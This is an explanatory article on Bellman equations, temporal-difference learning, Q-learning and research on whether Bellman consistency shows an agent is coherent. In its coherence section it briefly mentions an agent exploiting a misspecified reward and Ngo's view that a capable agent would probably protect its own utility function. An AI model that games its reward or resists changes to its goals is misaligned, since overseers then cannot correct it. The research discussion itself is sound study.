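# Bellman equations and self-consistency targets: training networks to agree with their own later predictions

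## Value functions, the Bellman equation and two kinds of error

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns what to do by acting and receiving numerical rewards. Most of its algorithms estimate how much reward the agent can still expect from its current state, and these estimates have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a chess program rates its chance of winning at 70 percent. Each side then makes exactly the move the program predicted, and the program now rates its chance at 40 percent. At least one of the two estimates must be wrong, and we can tell this before the game ends. Temporal-difference learning and related methods use such inconsistencies to train a network, by moving its present estimate towards its own estimate one or more steps later.

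This training aims to satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, whose book *Dynamic Programming* appeared in 1957. The equation remains central to the field. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook covering the foundations through to reasoning models, Bista (2026) lists "Bellman consistency" first among the ideas a newcomer should understand before memorizing any algorithm.

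### Rewards, policies and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto (2018) lay out in full in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook. At each time step, the agent observes a state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. One of their examples is an office robot that collects empty cans. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search and somebody has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. The process is "Markov" if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include everything about the past that affects those probabilities.

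The rewards define the agent's entire goal. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find ways to capture them and still lose the game. Making its value estimates more consistent with each other would not fix this problem.

Later rewards count for less. The discount factor gamma (γ), a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for each step of delay, and the return is the discounted sum of all the rewards from now on:

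G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

When γ is 0, only the next reward counts. A reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99, so γ also determines roughly how far ahead the agent looks.

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, possibly at random with set probabilities. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return from s onwards under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows the policy. Another of the textbook's examples is a golf hole where every stroke has a reward of −1. A player who only putts needs six strokes from the tee, so V(tee) is −6 under that policy. Driving first and then choosing the best club each time takes three strokes, so Q(tee, driver) is −3 under the best policy.

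### The Bellman equation

The return from now equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking the expectation of both sides gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy π:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ V(s′) ]

The sum runs over every action a, next state s′ and reward r. π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that the environment responds with s′ and r. The value of a state therefore equals the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, so there are as many equations as unknowns. In a finite process with γ below 1, the policy's true values are the only solution.

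Sutton and Barto solve the Bellman equations for a grid of 25 cells in which an agent moves at random in one of four directions, with γ = 0.9. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1. Leaving either of two special cells gives a reward of 10 or 5 and sends the agent elsewhere on the grid. All other moves give 0. The centre cell has a value of 0.7. Its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7, which average 0.75. Multiplying that average by γ gives 0.675, which rounds to 0.7.

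For the best possible policy, a maximum over actions replaces the average over the policy's choices:

V∗(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ V∗(s′) ]

Q∗(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′) ]

Textbooks call this form the Bellman optimality equation. The maximum makes the equations nonlinear, but they still have a single solution in a finite process. On the same grid, the centre cell's value rises from 0.7 to 17.8, which is 0.9 times its best neighbour's value of 19.8.

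### The appeal of consistent values

An agent that has V∗ needs to look only one step ahead. It compares the states that its actions lead to, and because V∗ already accounts for everything that can follow, the action that looks best after one step is also best in the long run. With Q∗ the agent does not have to look ahead at all. It reads off one value for each available action and picks the action with the highest value, without needing a model of how the environment works. Sutton and Barto describe Q∗ as a cache of the results of all one-step searches, which requires storing a number for every pair of state and action, while V∗ needs only one for every state.

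Training for consistency is attractive because it can replace repeated search. A program that plans purely by search works through the tree of possible continuations again at every move, then discards most of that work. If a network's Q-values satisfy the optimality equation, its weights already hold the results. The planning is done once, during training, and each later decision requires only evaluating the network.

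Solving the equations exactly requires accurate knowledge of the environment, enough computation, and states with the Markov property, and real problems rarely meet all three conditions. Backgammon has known rules and its positions are Markov states, but there are about 10²⁰ positions, and a table with four bytes for each would fill 400 million terabytes. Practical systems therefore approximate the solution, mostly from experience.

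### Learning values from data

The simplest way to estimate a state's value is to follow the policy, record the return after each visit to that state, and average the returns. Bootstrapping replaces most of that return with the network's own estimate of a later state's value. Suppose the can-collecting robot searches for one step with a high battery, and the battery drops to low. The robot moves its estimate for searching with a high battery towards the reward it just received plus γ times its current estimate for a low battery, without waiting to see what rewards follow.

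Function approximation means representing values with shared parameters. A backgammon network has far fewer weights than the game has positions, so correcting the value estimate for one position also changes the estimates for others. This lets the network assign sensible values to positions that were not in its training data, but it also means that an error in one estimate can spread to others.

The visited distribution is how often each combination of state and action occurs in the training data. A robot that recharges whenever its battery runs low will produce plenty of data about searching with a high charge but none about searching with a low one.

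Learning is on-policy if the data come from the policy whose values the agent is estimating, as when a backgammon program evaluates its own style of play from games it played in that style. It is off-policy if the data come from a different policy, as when the same program estimates the values of the best play from games in which it made every tenth move at random to explore. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has to learn a policy from a fixed dataset, such as a hospital's records of past treatment, and cannot try anything out. If no doctor ever gave a certain dose, for example, the records contain no observation of its effect, and more training cannot add one.

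### Bellman error and value error

A trained network's estimates will rarely satisfy the Bellman equation exactly, and there are two ways to say how far off they are. For a given policy, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, define them as follows, where E stands for the expected value:

Bellman error = Q(s, a) − E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Value error = Q(s, a) − the true value of taking a in s

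Bellman error is thus a disagreement between estimates, whereas value error is how far an estimate is from the true value. A small example shows the difference. State A leads to B, and B leads to C, with a single action in each state, so V and Q coincide. The only reward is 10, received on leaving C, and γ is 0.9. The true values of A, B and C are therefore 8.1, 9 and 10. Suppose the network wrongly estimates B at 5 but has the other two right.

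| State | True value | Estimate | Reward plus discounted next estimate | Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.1 | 8.1 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 3.6 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | −4 | −4 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 | 0 |

Only B's estimate is wrong, but A has a Bellman error nearly as large because its correct estimate is compared with a target computed from B's. An algorithm that updated A first would lower its estimate from the true value of 8.1 to 4.5, and A would recover only after B had. The Bellman error of a state equals its own value error minus γ times the expected value error of the next state, which at A gives 0 − 0.9 × (−4) = 3.6. A large Bellman error therefore shows that neighbouring estimates disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

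By contrast, errors in the same direction partly cancel. If all three estimates are 1 above the true values, at 9.1, 10 and 11, the Bellman errors are 0.1 at A and B and 1 at C. The estimates are all equally wrong, but the Bellman error matches the full value error only at C, where the estimate is compared with an actual reward. Fujimoto and colleagues give a starker example with γ at 0.99. If a value function is too high by 1 everywhere, its Bellman error is 0.01 everywhere. If it is off by 1 up or down at random, its expected absolute Bellman error is 1. Both value functions are equally far from the true values, but the first has a Bellman error a hundred times smaller. The Bellman error is zero for every state and action exactly when the value error is. Away from zero, only loose bounds link the two.

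People still use the Bellman error because it is usually the only one they can compute. Computing the value error requires the true value, which means either having a full description of the environment or running the policy many times from the same state and averaging the returns. Fujimoto and colleagues could do the latter because they ran their tests in a physics simulator, but nobody can do it with a hospital patient. The Bellman error requires only the rewards and next states in ordinary training data, along with the network's own estimates.

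A recorded transition shows only one of several possible outcomes, so the difference computed from it, called the temporal-difference error, is a noisy sample of the Bellman error. If a state gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability and the episode then ends, the correct estimate of its value is 5. That estimate has a Bellman error of zero, but every transition produces a temporal-difference error of −5 or +5. Only the average of many such samples recovers the Bellman error. The two errors are equal on every transition if both the environment and the policy are deterministic, which is one reason Fujimoto and colleagues chose a deterministic simulator.

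### States outside the data

Consistent values are guaranteed to be the true values only if the equation holds at every state, but training enforces it only on the transitions in the data. If the records of the chain lack the last transition, the one out of C, they contain only the steps from A to B and from B to C, both without reward. Estimates of 16.2, 18 and 20 for A, B and C then fit the records perfectly, as do three zeros and infinitely many other sets of numbers in the same proportions, including the true values. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity arises whenever the data lack a state and action that the policy would go on to reach. In the chain, the estimate at C depends on how weights fitted to A and B happen to extend to it, and any error there carries over to A and B.

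Sutton and Barto count it as a strength of reinforcement learning that it can concentrate on the states an agent actually encounters, even if it neglects others. Their example is TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s. It played with exceptional skill, but they suggest that it may have made bad decisions in a large fraction of all possible positions, ones that never come up against expert opponents. This claim is a plausible conjecture rather than a measurement. Their reasoning holds as long as the agent keeps meeting the kinds of states it met in training. That condition fails when an opponent steers for strange positions, or when a new policy learned from old records prefers actions that the records hardly contain. The Bellman equation alone does not settle what, if anything, training for consistency guarantees for states and actions it did not visit.

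## Whether satisfying the Bellman equation makes an agent coherent

If the Bellman equation holds at every state, the values are correct for the reward in the equation. This guarantee assumes that the reward is known. Someone studying a finished AI system often doesn't know what, if anything, it is trying to achieve, and wants to find out whether it pursues any goal consistently. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024) that the Bellman equation can help with this too, provided the goal lies far enough in the future. The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI.

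### Tables whose entries fit together

Wentworth starts with a cache, a table in which a program stores results so that it does not have to compute them again. In a table of Fibonacci numbers, each entry should be the sum of the two before it. If three successive entries are 3, 5 and 11, we can tell there is an error without looking at the rest of the table. He calls a cache coherent when every such small group of entries satisfies the relation that should hold between them. If a Fibonacci table is coherent and its first two entries are right, the whole table is right.

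He then applies this to a game. The player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns, on each of which they choose one of four operations:

- double the number if it is divisible by 5, otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, otherwise triple it and add 1

An operation that would take the number out of range does nothing. Only the number held at the end earns points. The value of a number n at time t is the best final score the player can still reach from there. Since nothing earns points along the way, the Bellman equation has no reward term:

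V(n, t) = max over the four operations f of V(f(n), t + 1)

From 23, the operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so the entry for 23 must equal the largest of those four entries one turn later.

Suppose the final score is the number the player holds at the end, and the player holds 23 with two turns left. Moving to 25 is better than moving to 70, because tripling 25 and adding 1 on the last turn gives 76, while 70 can only reach 72. The entries for the next turn are 76 at 25 and 72 at 70, so a player who compares them moves to 25. If every entry satisfies the equation and the final entries match the real scores, choosing the highest next entry on each turn gives the best possible final score from any starting number.

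Now suppose the lowest final number wins. The best play from 23 is to go to 22 and then 11. The numbers in the table change, but the entry for 23 must still be the maximum of the same four entries. The goal directly sets only the final entries, and the available operations determine the equations for the rest. Wentworth concludes that the coherence conditions depend on the environment and not on the agent's goal. We could then check a system's values without knowing its goal. If the values break the conditions, he says, the system does not maximize any utility function over final outcomes, meaning any way of scoring them.

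An agent can play optimally even if its table of values violates the Bellman equation. If we add 1 to every entry for turn 5 in a correct table, the equation fails between turns 4 and 5 and between turns 5 and 6. The player still makes the same moves, because each choice only compares entries for the same turn. To judge whether an agent's behaviour is coherent, we therefore have to ask whether its choices fit some table that satisfies the equation, even if the agent stores a different table or none at all.

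### Circular choices

Wentworth's essay goes on to ask this question about policies. His example is an agent that starts with one of three foods and always makes the same swap:

- with a cookie, it swaps for a carrot when it could keep the cookie
- with a carrot, it swaps for a pizza when it could keep the carrot
- with a pizza, it swaps for a cookie when it could keep the pizza

If each choice reveals a strict preference, the carrot must have a higher value than the cookie, the pizza than the carrot, and the cookie than the pizza. The cookie's value would then have to be higher than itself, so no value function fits these choices.

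The argument depends on how we treat ties. Wentworth considers a rule that an agent must choose at random between equally good options. The agent in the example never randomizes, so under this rule it has no ties and the contradiction stands. A weaker rule only forbids choosing the worse of two options. Under that rule the policy does fit a value function, but only one that assigns the same value to all three foods. With enough cycles of this kind, every outcome must have the same value, so any choice would maximize the function.

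A follow-up post, Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), proves a general version for environments without chance in which only the final state has value. Some policies are optimal only if all final states are equally good. The simplest is never moving in an environment where the agent could go from any state to any other at every step. If this policy is optimal, state A must be at least as good as state B, because the agent stays in A when it could move to B. By the same reasoning, B must be at least as good as A. This holds for every pair, so all the states must be equally good.

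The general proof uses the same idea. If the policy picks A over B from one state and B over A from another at the same time step, A and B must have equal values, and so must the final states the policy reaches from them. A policy fails exactly when its contradictory choices together require all the final states to have equal values.

### Rewards along the way

These results require that nothing before the end earns any reward. A derivation in the comments under Wentworth's essay shows why. Let u(t, x, a) be the reward for taking action a in state x at time t, and let x′ be the state that follows. For any value function V at all, we can define

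u(t, x, a) = V(x, t) − V(x′, t + 1)

(The comment gives the difference with its sign reversed.) The reward plus the next value then equals V(x, t) for every action, so the Bellman equation holds. All actions are equally good under this reward, but we can make any policy the only optimal one by subtracting 1 from the reward of every action it does not take. V still satisfies the equation. Even the agent that swaps foods in a circle passes this test, since we can define a reward for swapping.

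Wentworth regards this as a reason to study distant goals, since short-term reward, he says, is consistent with the behaviour of a rock. In the follow-up he compares coherence to the laws of electric fields. Physicists can produce any field by placing charges appropriately, but where there are no charges the field must satisfy strict equations. Similarly, coherence restricts behaviour only when the agent is not collecting anything it values for its own sake.

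This leaves out many goals between the two. One commenter describes a man who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to act honourably at all times. He cares about more than the final state, yet unlike a rock, he plans ahead.

### Ngo's definition and the problem of identical states

Five years earlier, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had examined Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that we should expect highly capable agents to look coherent. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) considers two definitions of coherence. Under one, an agent is coherent if its choices fit a utility function in which each state's utility is some fixed value for that state plus the expected value of the best course of action from there. This is a Bellman equation with a reward for each state, so it allows for chance and for rewards along the way.

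It still rules out some behaviour. Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, although staying put was always possible. The fixed value of being in San Francisco now is the same whether the traveller leaves or stays, so it cannot explain the decision to leave. San Jose must therefore have higher utility than San Francisco. By the same reasoning, Berkeley must have higher utility than San Jose, and San Francisco higher than Berkeley, which is the same contradiction as with the cookie. The derivation from the comments avoids the contradiction only because it attaches rewards to actions.

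Ngo's other definition lets the agent care about the whole history of the world. The traveller may then like going in circles, and no behaviour is incoherent. Ngo knew of no theorem that says an agent must care about states instead of histories, and he thought many human goals concern histories, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. No single moment contains enough information to tell whether that has happened, since records can disappear or be false. He also pointed out that coherence theorems do not require an agent to keep the same utility function over time, though he accepted that a very capable agent would probably protect its own.

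Ngo also objects that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. A traveller who comes back is older and has new memories. Strictly speaking, every choice is then between new outcomes, so no series of choices can be inconsistent. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour and preferred the openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later noted that he was no longer confident in the two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

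Wentworth's version has the same difficulty. Dylan Xu, who posts as dx26, made the point in a comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents*. If the environment is a tree, with at most one route from any state to any other, every policy is coherent, however erratic. One way to construct suitable values is to start with 1 and halve the value each time the path departs from the policy's choice. In every state, the policy's choice then keeps the current value and the alternatives have half of it, so the equation holds without any reward along the way.

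Language models fit this description if we treat the text so far as the state. Each new token (a word or piece of a word) makes the text longer, and two different texts can never become identical. By this test every language model is coherent, which Xu finds unsatisfying.

Paths in real environments do rejoin, at least as far as anyone can measure, so contradictory choices are possible there, but identifying them requires deciding which states count as the same. In chess, different orders of moves often lead to the same position, and two people can take different routes to the same bank balance. Ngo had already seen the problem with deciding which states are the same. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, we call that inconsistent because we treat the two offers as equal, but no theorem requires an agent to ignore the differences that we ignore. For a language model,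 we might group texts by the answer they lead to. The test for coherence would then no longer be trivial, but its result would depend on the grouping.

### Chance and approximation

Wentworth's original essay covers neither chance nor approximation, and he says only that he expects a weaker form of the argument to hold for both. In the exact case, contradictory choices between two states show that the states have equal values. The follow-up sketches an argument, without fully proving it, that if a policy comes within a small margin of the best possible outcome, such choices show only that the values differ by at most about that margin. The margins add up when several contradictions link two final states, so the values of those states can still differ substantially if the chain is long.

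Wentworth says the theorem is also easy to extend to environments that respond randomly. Uncertainty about the current state is much harder to add, and he says it "completely destroys the proof". An agent that cannot see which state it is in cannot choose by comparing the values of states. It may also have reason to store information for later, which the theorem does not cover.

*Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) describes a related training problem, although it uses "coherence" to mean a good fit between an agent and its surroundings. When the observed state leaves out relevant history, the Bellman equation treats the effect of that history as noise. An agent then has trouble learning that writing a note now can help it act better later.

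### Measuring coherence in toy environments

*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024) measures coherence as a ratio instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. A policy's coherence is the probability of getting it by drawing a random reward function and then picking a policy that is optimal for it, divided by the probability of getting it by picking a random action for each state. A policy therefore scores highly if it is optimal for many reward functions.

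Computing this directly is impractical, so they trained a classifier to guess which method had produced a policy. If each method produces the same number of policies and the classifier gives a probability p that a policy is optimal for some random reward, the estimated ratio is p/(1 − p). For example, p = 0.8 gives a coherence of 4.

The environments had 10 states and 4 actions, and the agent could always stay where it was. The best clue for telling optimal policies from random ones was how often a policy stayed in place forever, which random policies did more often. The next best was how many other states the agent could reach in one step from the states it visited. A small neural network did no better than logistic regression. In environments without such structure, where the transitions were random, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so a classifier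 had hardly anything to detect.

A follow-up post, *Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies* (2024), moved to Taxi, a standard test environment in which a simulated taxi picks up and delivers a passenger. The classifiers learned to separate 50 policies trained with rewards only in terminal states from 50 trained with random rewards everywhere. The post then describes a test closer to Wentworth's idea, in which trained policies had 70 to 80 of their actions changed so that the taxi got stuck in loops. According to the post, the classifiers' ratings matched intuition.

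A later version of the work, Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), had less encouraging results. The scrambled policies received roughly the same ratings as the originals. Xu and Rivera then changed every action in the scrambled policies but kept the taxi standing still wherever it had before, and the ratings again did not change. The classifiers had apparently learned to measure how often a policy stays in place, and missed the contradictions that Wentworth's definition is about. Xu and Rivera call their Taxi tests inconclusive.

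### Consistency with a given reward or with some goal

Xu and Rivera also tested the Bellman equation itself. While a table of Q-values learned the normal Taxi task, they measured the following gap every 400 episodes:

| Q(s, a) − γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) |

The gap grew, whereas it should have shrunk towards zero if only a distant goal mattered. The researchers take this as a sign that a Bellman equation without rewards along the way is a very strong assumption and may not capture what people mean by goal-directed.

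Taxi's rewards suggest an explanation for the measurement. An ordinary step gives −1, an illegal pick-up or drop-off gives −10, and a delivery gives +20. A table with the correct values satisfies Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), so its gap is the size of the reward, which is 1 for an ordinary step and 10 for an illegal pick-up. A table of zeros has learned nothing and has no gap. If the table starts near zero, successful training should therefore increase the gap. The measurement is what we would expect from a table that is becoming consistent with Taxi's rewards.

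Temporal-difference learning aims at this kind of consistency, with a reward that somebody has specified. The Bellman error is also the amount by which the reward would have to change to make the estimates correct. In the earlier chain from A to B to C, where the network wrongly estimated B at 5, the errors were 3.6, −4 and 0. Those estimates are wrong for the real reward, but all three would be correct if the reward were 3.6 for leaving A and −4 for leaving B.

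Evidence that an agent has some consistent goal does not show that training instilled the intended one. A large Bellman error also does not show that an agent has no goal, since it only measures how well the agent's values fit one particular reward. A commenter on the toy theorem asks why we should expect a trained system to come from the restricted set of agents that maximize something about the final outcome. The theorem describes that set but does not establish how likely training is to produce a member of it. The case for expecting one is strongest when the training reward arrives only at the end, as in a game scored by winning or losing, because training then enforces the equation Wentworth has in mind.

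## How a network is trained to agree with its own later predictions

Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of rain on Saturday every day. On Monday she says 50 percent, and on Tuesday 75 percent. She could wait until Saturday and compare each forecast with the actual weather. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) proposed comparing each forecast with the next one instead. Monday's forecast was lower than Tuesday's, so she should raise her forecasts for conditions like Monday's, and she can do so on Tuesday. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program had already adjusted its evaluation of each position by comparing it with its evaluation of the next. Sutton was the first to study the method apart from the larger systems that used it, and named it temporal-difference (TD) learning.

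### A forecast as the target

Let Pₜ be the forecast at time t, z the eventual outcome and α the step size, which sets how far each update goes. The gradient ∇Pₜ lists how strongly each of the network's weights affects Pₜ. Ordinary regression on the outcome changes the weights by

α (z − Pₜ) ∇Pₜ

and the simplest TD rule changes them by

α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) ∇Pₜ

The rule compares each forecast except the last with the next forecast instead of the outcome, z. The last forecast has no successor, so the rule compares it with z, and this is the only comparison that uses the actual weather.

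An estimate can be a better training target than the actual outcome. Sutton illustrates this with a board game in which long experience shows that a certain position loses 90 percent of the time. In one game, a player reaches a position nobody has seen before, moves from there into the bad position, and then wins anyway. Regression on the outcome would treat the new position as a winning one, because the only game that included it was won. A TD update would move its value towards a 10 percent chance of winning, which is a better estimate because the win depended on luck that came after the bad position.

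Sutton also describes a case where TD does worse. If the bad position always leads to a win when it follows the new one, then 10 percent is the wrong value for the new position. The state in that game leaves out history that affects the outcome, so it lacks the Markov property.

### The random-walk experiment

Sutton tested the method on a random walk along seven positions in a row. Each walk starts in the middle and steps left or right with equal probability until it reaches either end. The task is to estimate the probability of finishing at the right-hand end from each of the five inner positions. From left to right, the correct answers are 1/6, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 5/6. Each inner position had its own weight, so the learner was filling in a table of five numbers.

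He generated 100 training sets of 10 walks each and ran seven versions of the algorithm on all of them. The versions differed in a parameter λ (lambda), between 0 and 1. Whenever the forecast changes, the algorithm adjusts the earlier forecasts in the same walk as well, and the adjustment shrinks by a factor of λ for each step back. With λ at 0, only the latest forecast moves, as in the rule above. With λ at 1, all the later changes count in full, and they add up to the difference between the forecast and the outcome:

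(Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) + (Pₜ₊₂ − Pₜ₊₁) + … + (z − last forecast) = z − Pₜ

That version is therefore the same as regression on outcomes, provided the weights stay fixed during a walk.

In the first experiment, Sutton presented each training set repeatedly until the weights stopped changing. The estimates were most accurate with λ at 0 and least accurate with λ at 1. The journal later printed an erratum correcting the paper's graph of this result. The corrected graph's scale runs only from 0.19 to 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.01 for each point, so the advantage of setting λ to 0 was clear but modest.

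Regression finds the values that best fit the recorded outcomes, but with only 10 walks, those values are not the best predictions for new walks. Sutton proved that repeated TD updates with λ at 0 instead converge to the values that would be exactly right if the frequencies of the moves in the data were the true probabilities. The estimate for a later position uses every walk that passed through it, which improves the estimates for earlier positions even if few walks visited them.

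In the second experiment, Sutton ran the algorithm once through each training set, starting with every estimate at 0.5 and updating after each walk. He used the best step size for each λ. Regression again came last, but the best λ was now about 0.3. With λ at 0, a first walk that goes straight from the middle to the right-hand end changes only the estimate for the last inner position, because each earlier estimate still equals the next one. More passes would carry the change back one position at a time. Working through each walk backwards would carry it all the way back in one pass, and Sutton recommends this for learning from an existing database.

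These were favourable conditions for TD. A table can hold any five numbers, so correcting one estimate could not make another worse, and the data came from the same process whose values he wanted to estimate.

### The TD update

With rewards and a discount factor, the update becomes

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The target r + γV(s′) is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with one observed reward and next state replacing the average over all possible ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts this with dynamic programming, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and updates every state in each sweep. A learner that has only observed transitions can reduce the sampled error for one state and action at a time.

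For a network with weights w, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, give the corresponding change as

α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ] ∇V(s)

The same weights produce V(s′), but the update treats the target as a fixed number and computes a gradient only for the left-hand side of the equation. Textbooks call this a semi-gradient method because it follows only part of the gradient of the squared error.

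In the earlier chain from A to B to C, the estimates were 8.1, 5 and 10, and only B's was wrong. With a step size of 0.5, updating B toward its target of 0.9 × 10 = 9 raises its estimate from 5 to 7. Updating A toward its target of 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 then lowers its estimate from 8.1 to 7.2. This second update reduces the disagreement between A and B but makes A's estimate less accurate.

If we keep updating B and then A, B rises to 8 and A stays at 7.2, which is 0.9 × 8. On the third pass, B reaches 8.5 and A recovers to about 7.4. Both keep moving towards their true values of 9 and 8.1, because the reward at the end of the chain keeps C at 10.

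### Q-learning and longer targets

Q-learning applies the same idea to the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Again, the update changes only the left-hand side. The maximum makes the method off-policy. Suppose the can-collecting robot collects a can for a reward of 1 and its battery drops to low. In that state, its current estimates are 8 for recharging and 3 for searching, but it searches anyway to explore. The Q-learning target is still 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2, as if the robot had chosen to recharge. Sarsa, an on-policy variant, uses the action the robot took, so its target is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7.

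Taking the maximum also introduces a bias. If two actions are both worth 8 and their estimates are 7 and 9, the estimates are right on average, but the maximum is 9. Double Q-learning reduces this overestimation by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to supply its value. When the first set's estimate for an action is too high, the second set's estimate will often be lower.

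A learner can also wait several steps before it bootstraps. The target after n steps is

r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₙ + γⁿ V(sₙ)

where sₙ is the state reached after n steps. With the original estimates in the chain, the one-step target for A is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The two-step target skips B's wrong estimate and uses C's, which gives 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. An error in the final estimate enters the target multiplied by γⁿ, so longer targets depend less on the network's own estimates. van Hasselt and colleagues note that such updates may be noisier, since they include more random rewards. The rewards along the way also reflect the actions in the data. If the robot spent two of those steps exploring, the target includes what exploring cost it.

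### Freezing the target

The TD formula treats the target as fixed, but in a network the target changes when the weights change. Suppose B and C share weights, and raising B's estimate by 2 also raises C's by 1. The target for B then goes up by 0.9, so part of the gap between B's estimate and its target reopens. In bad cases, the estimates grow without limit.

A target network keeps the targets from shifting as soon as the network is updated. It is a delayed copy of the network, which the learner uses to compute all targets and only occasionally replaces with the current network. DQN, a DeepMind program that learned to play many Atari video games, combined Q-learning with this technique in 2015.

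Fitted Q-evaluation does the same when the aim is to estimate the values of a given policy from a fixed dataset. Fujimoto and colleagues write its loss as the average over all recorded transitions of

( Q(s, a) − [ r + γ Q̄(s′, a′) ] )²

where Q̄ is the frozen copy. The next action a′ comes from the policy under evaluation, even if the records show a different action at that point.

Between copies, training is ordinary regression with fixed labels. Suppose the copy holds the original estimates for the chain, and the network fits its targets perfectly. After the first round, the estimates for A, B and C are 4.5, 9 and 10. B is now right, but A has dropped because its target used B's old estimate. After the second round, the estimates are 8.1, 9 and 10, all correct. B's original error of −4 became an error of −3.6 at A, and it went no further because no state comes before A.

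This method repeatedly computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation and trains the network to reproduce the result. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that the goal of this method is not to make the Bellman error small.

### Moving both sides

Bellman residual minimization starts from the same loss but has no frozen copy:

( Q(s, a) − [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ] )²

Training now follows the full gradient, so both sides of the equation can move. In a table of state values, using half the squared error, one transition produces two changes:

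V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

V(s′) ← V(s′) − α γ [ r + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

The first line is the TD update, and the second changes the next state's estimate to bring the target closer to the current state's estimate. At B, the difference in brackets is 9 − 5 = 4. With a step size of 0.5, B rises from 5 to 7 as before, but C falls from its correct value of 10 to 10 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 8.2.

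The new target for B is 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.38, so this update has cut the disagreement at B from 4 to 0.38, while the TD update only cut it to 2. But the value errors of B and C now add up to 3.8, compared with 2 after the TD update. The method is better than TD at reducing the Bellman error but worse at correcting the values.

C's value depends only on what happens after C, so a wrong estimate at B is no reason to change the estimate at C. The next time the data include the step out of C, the reward of 10 will pull C's estimate back up. The second change sometimes helps. If the next update is at A, where the estimate is still 8.1, B's estimate rises from 7 to 7.81 because A's happens to be right. Nothing in the formula indicates which of the two estimates is more accurate.

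Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, analysed this approach, which he called the residual gradient method. He found that it converges reliably but can be very slow, and proposed mixing it with the ordinary TD update. The slowness appears in a long chain of states if every estimate is 1 too high and γ is 0.99, as in the earlier example. The Bellman error is then only 0.01 almost everywhere, and one pass of TD updates lowers each estimate by 0.01 times the step size. In a pass of residual updates, each state in the middle of the chain is lowered by the same amount for its own transition but raised by 0.0099 times the step size for the transition before it, so its estimate falls by only a hundredth as much.

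### The double-sampling problem

Residual minimization has another difficulty when the environment is random. Suppose state S leads to X or Y with equal probability and no reward. The episode then ends with a reward of 10 from X or 0 from Y. With γ at 0.9, the true values are 10 for X, 0 for Y and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for S. If the estimates already equal these values, every Bellman error is zero and nothing should change.

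A recorded step from S to X has a target of 9. The residual update raises S and lowers X to reduce the apparent gap of 4.5. A step from S to Y has a target of 0, so the update lowers S and raises Y. Over many episodes the changes to S cancel, but these steps always lower X and raise Y. Updates from the rewards received on leaving X and Y have the opposite effect. With small steps and unlimited data, the estimates settle at about 7.8 for X and 2.2 for Y, while S stays at its correct value.

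The cause is that the average of a square is larger than the square of the average:

average squared TD error = (Bellman error)² + variance of [ r + γ V(s′) ]

At the true values, the first term is zero and the second is 4.5² = 20.25. The network can reduce the second term by moving the values of X and Y closer together. The gradient from a single observed next state is therefore a biased estimate of the gradient of the squared Bellman error.

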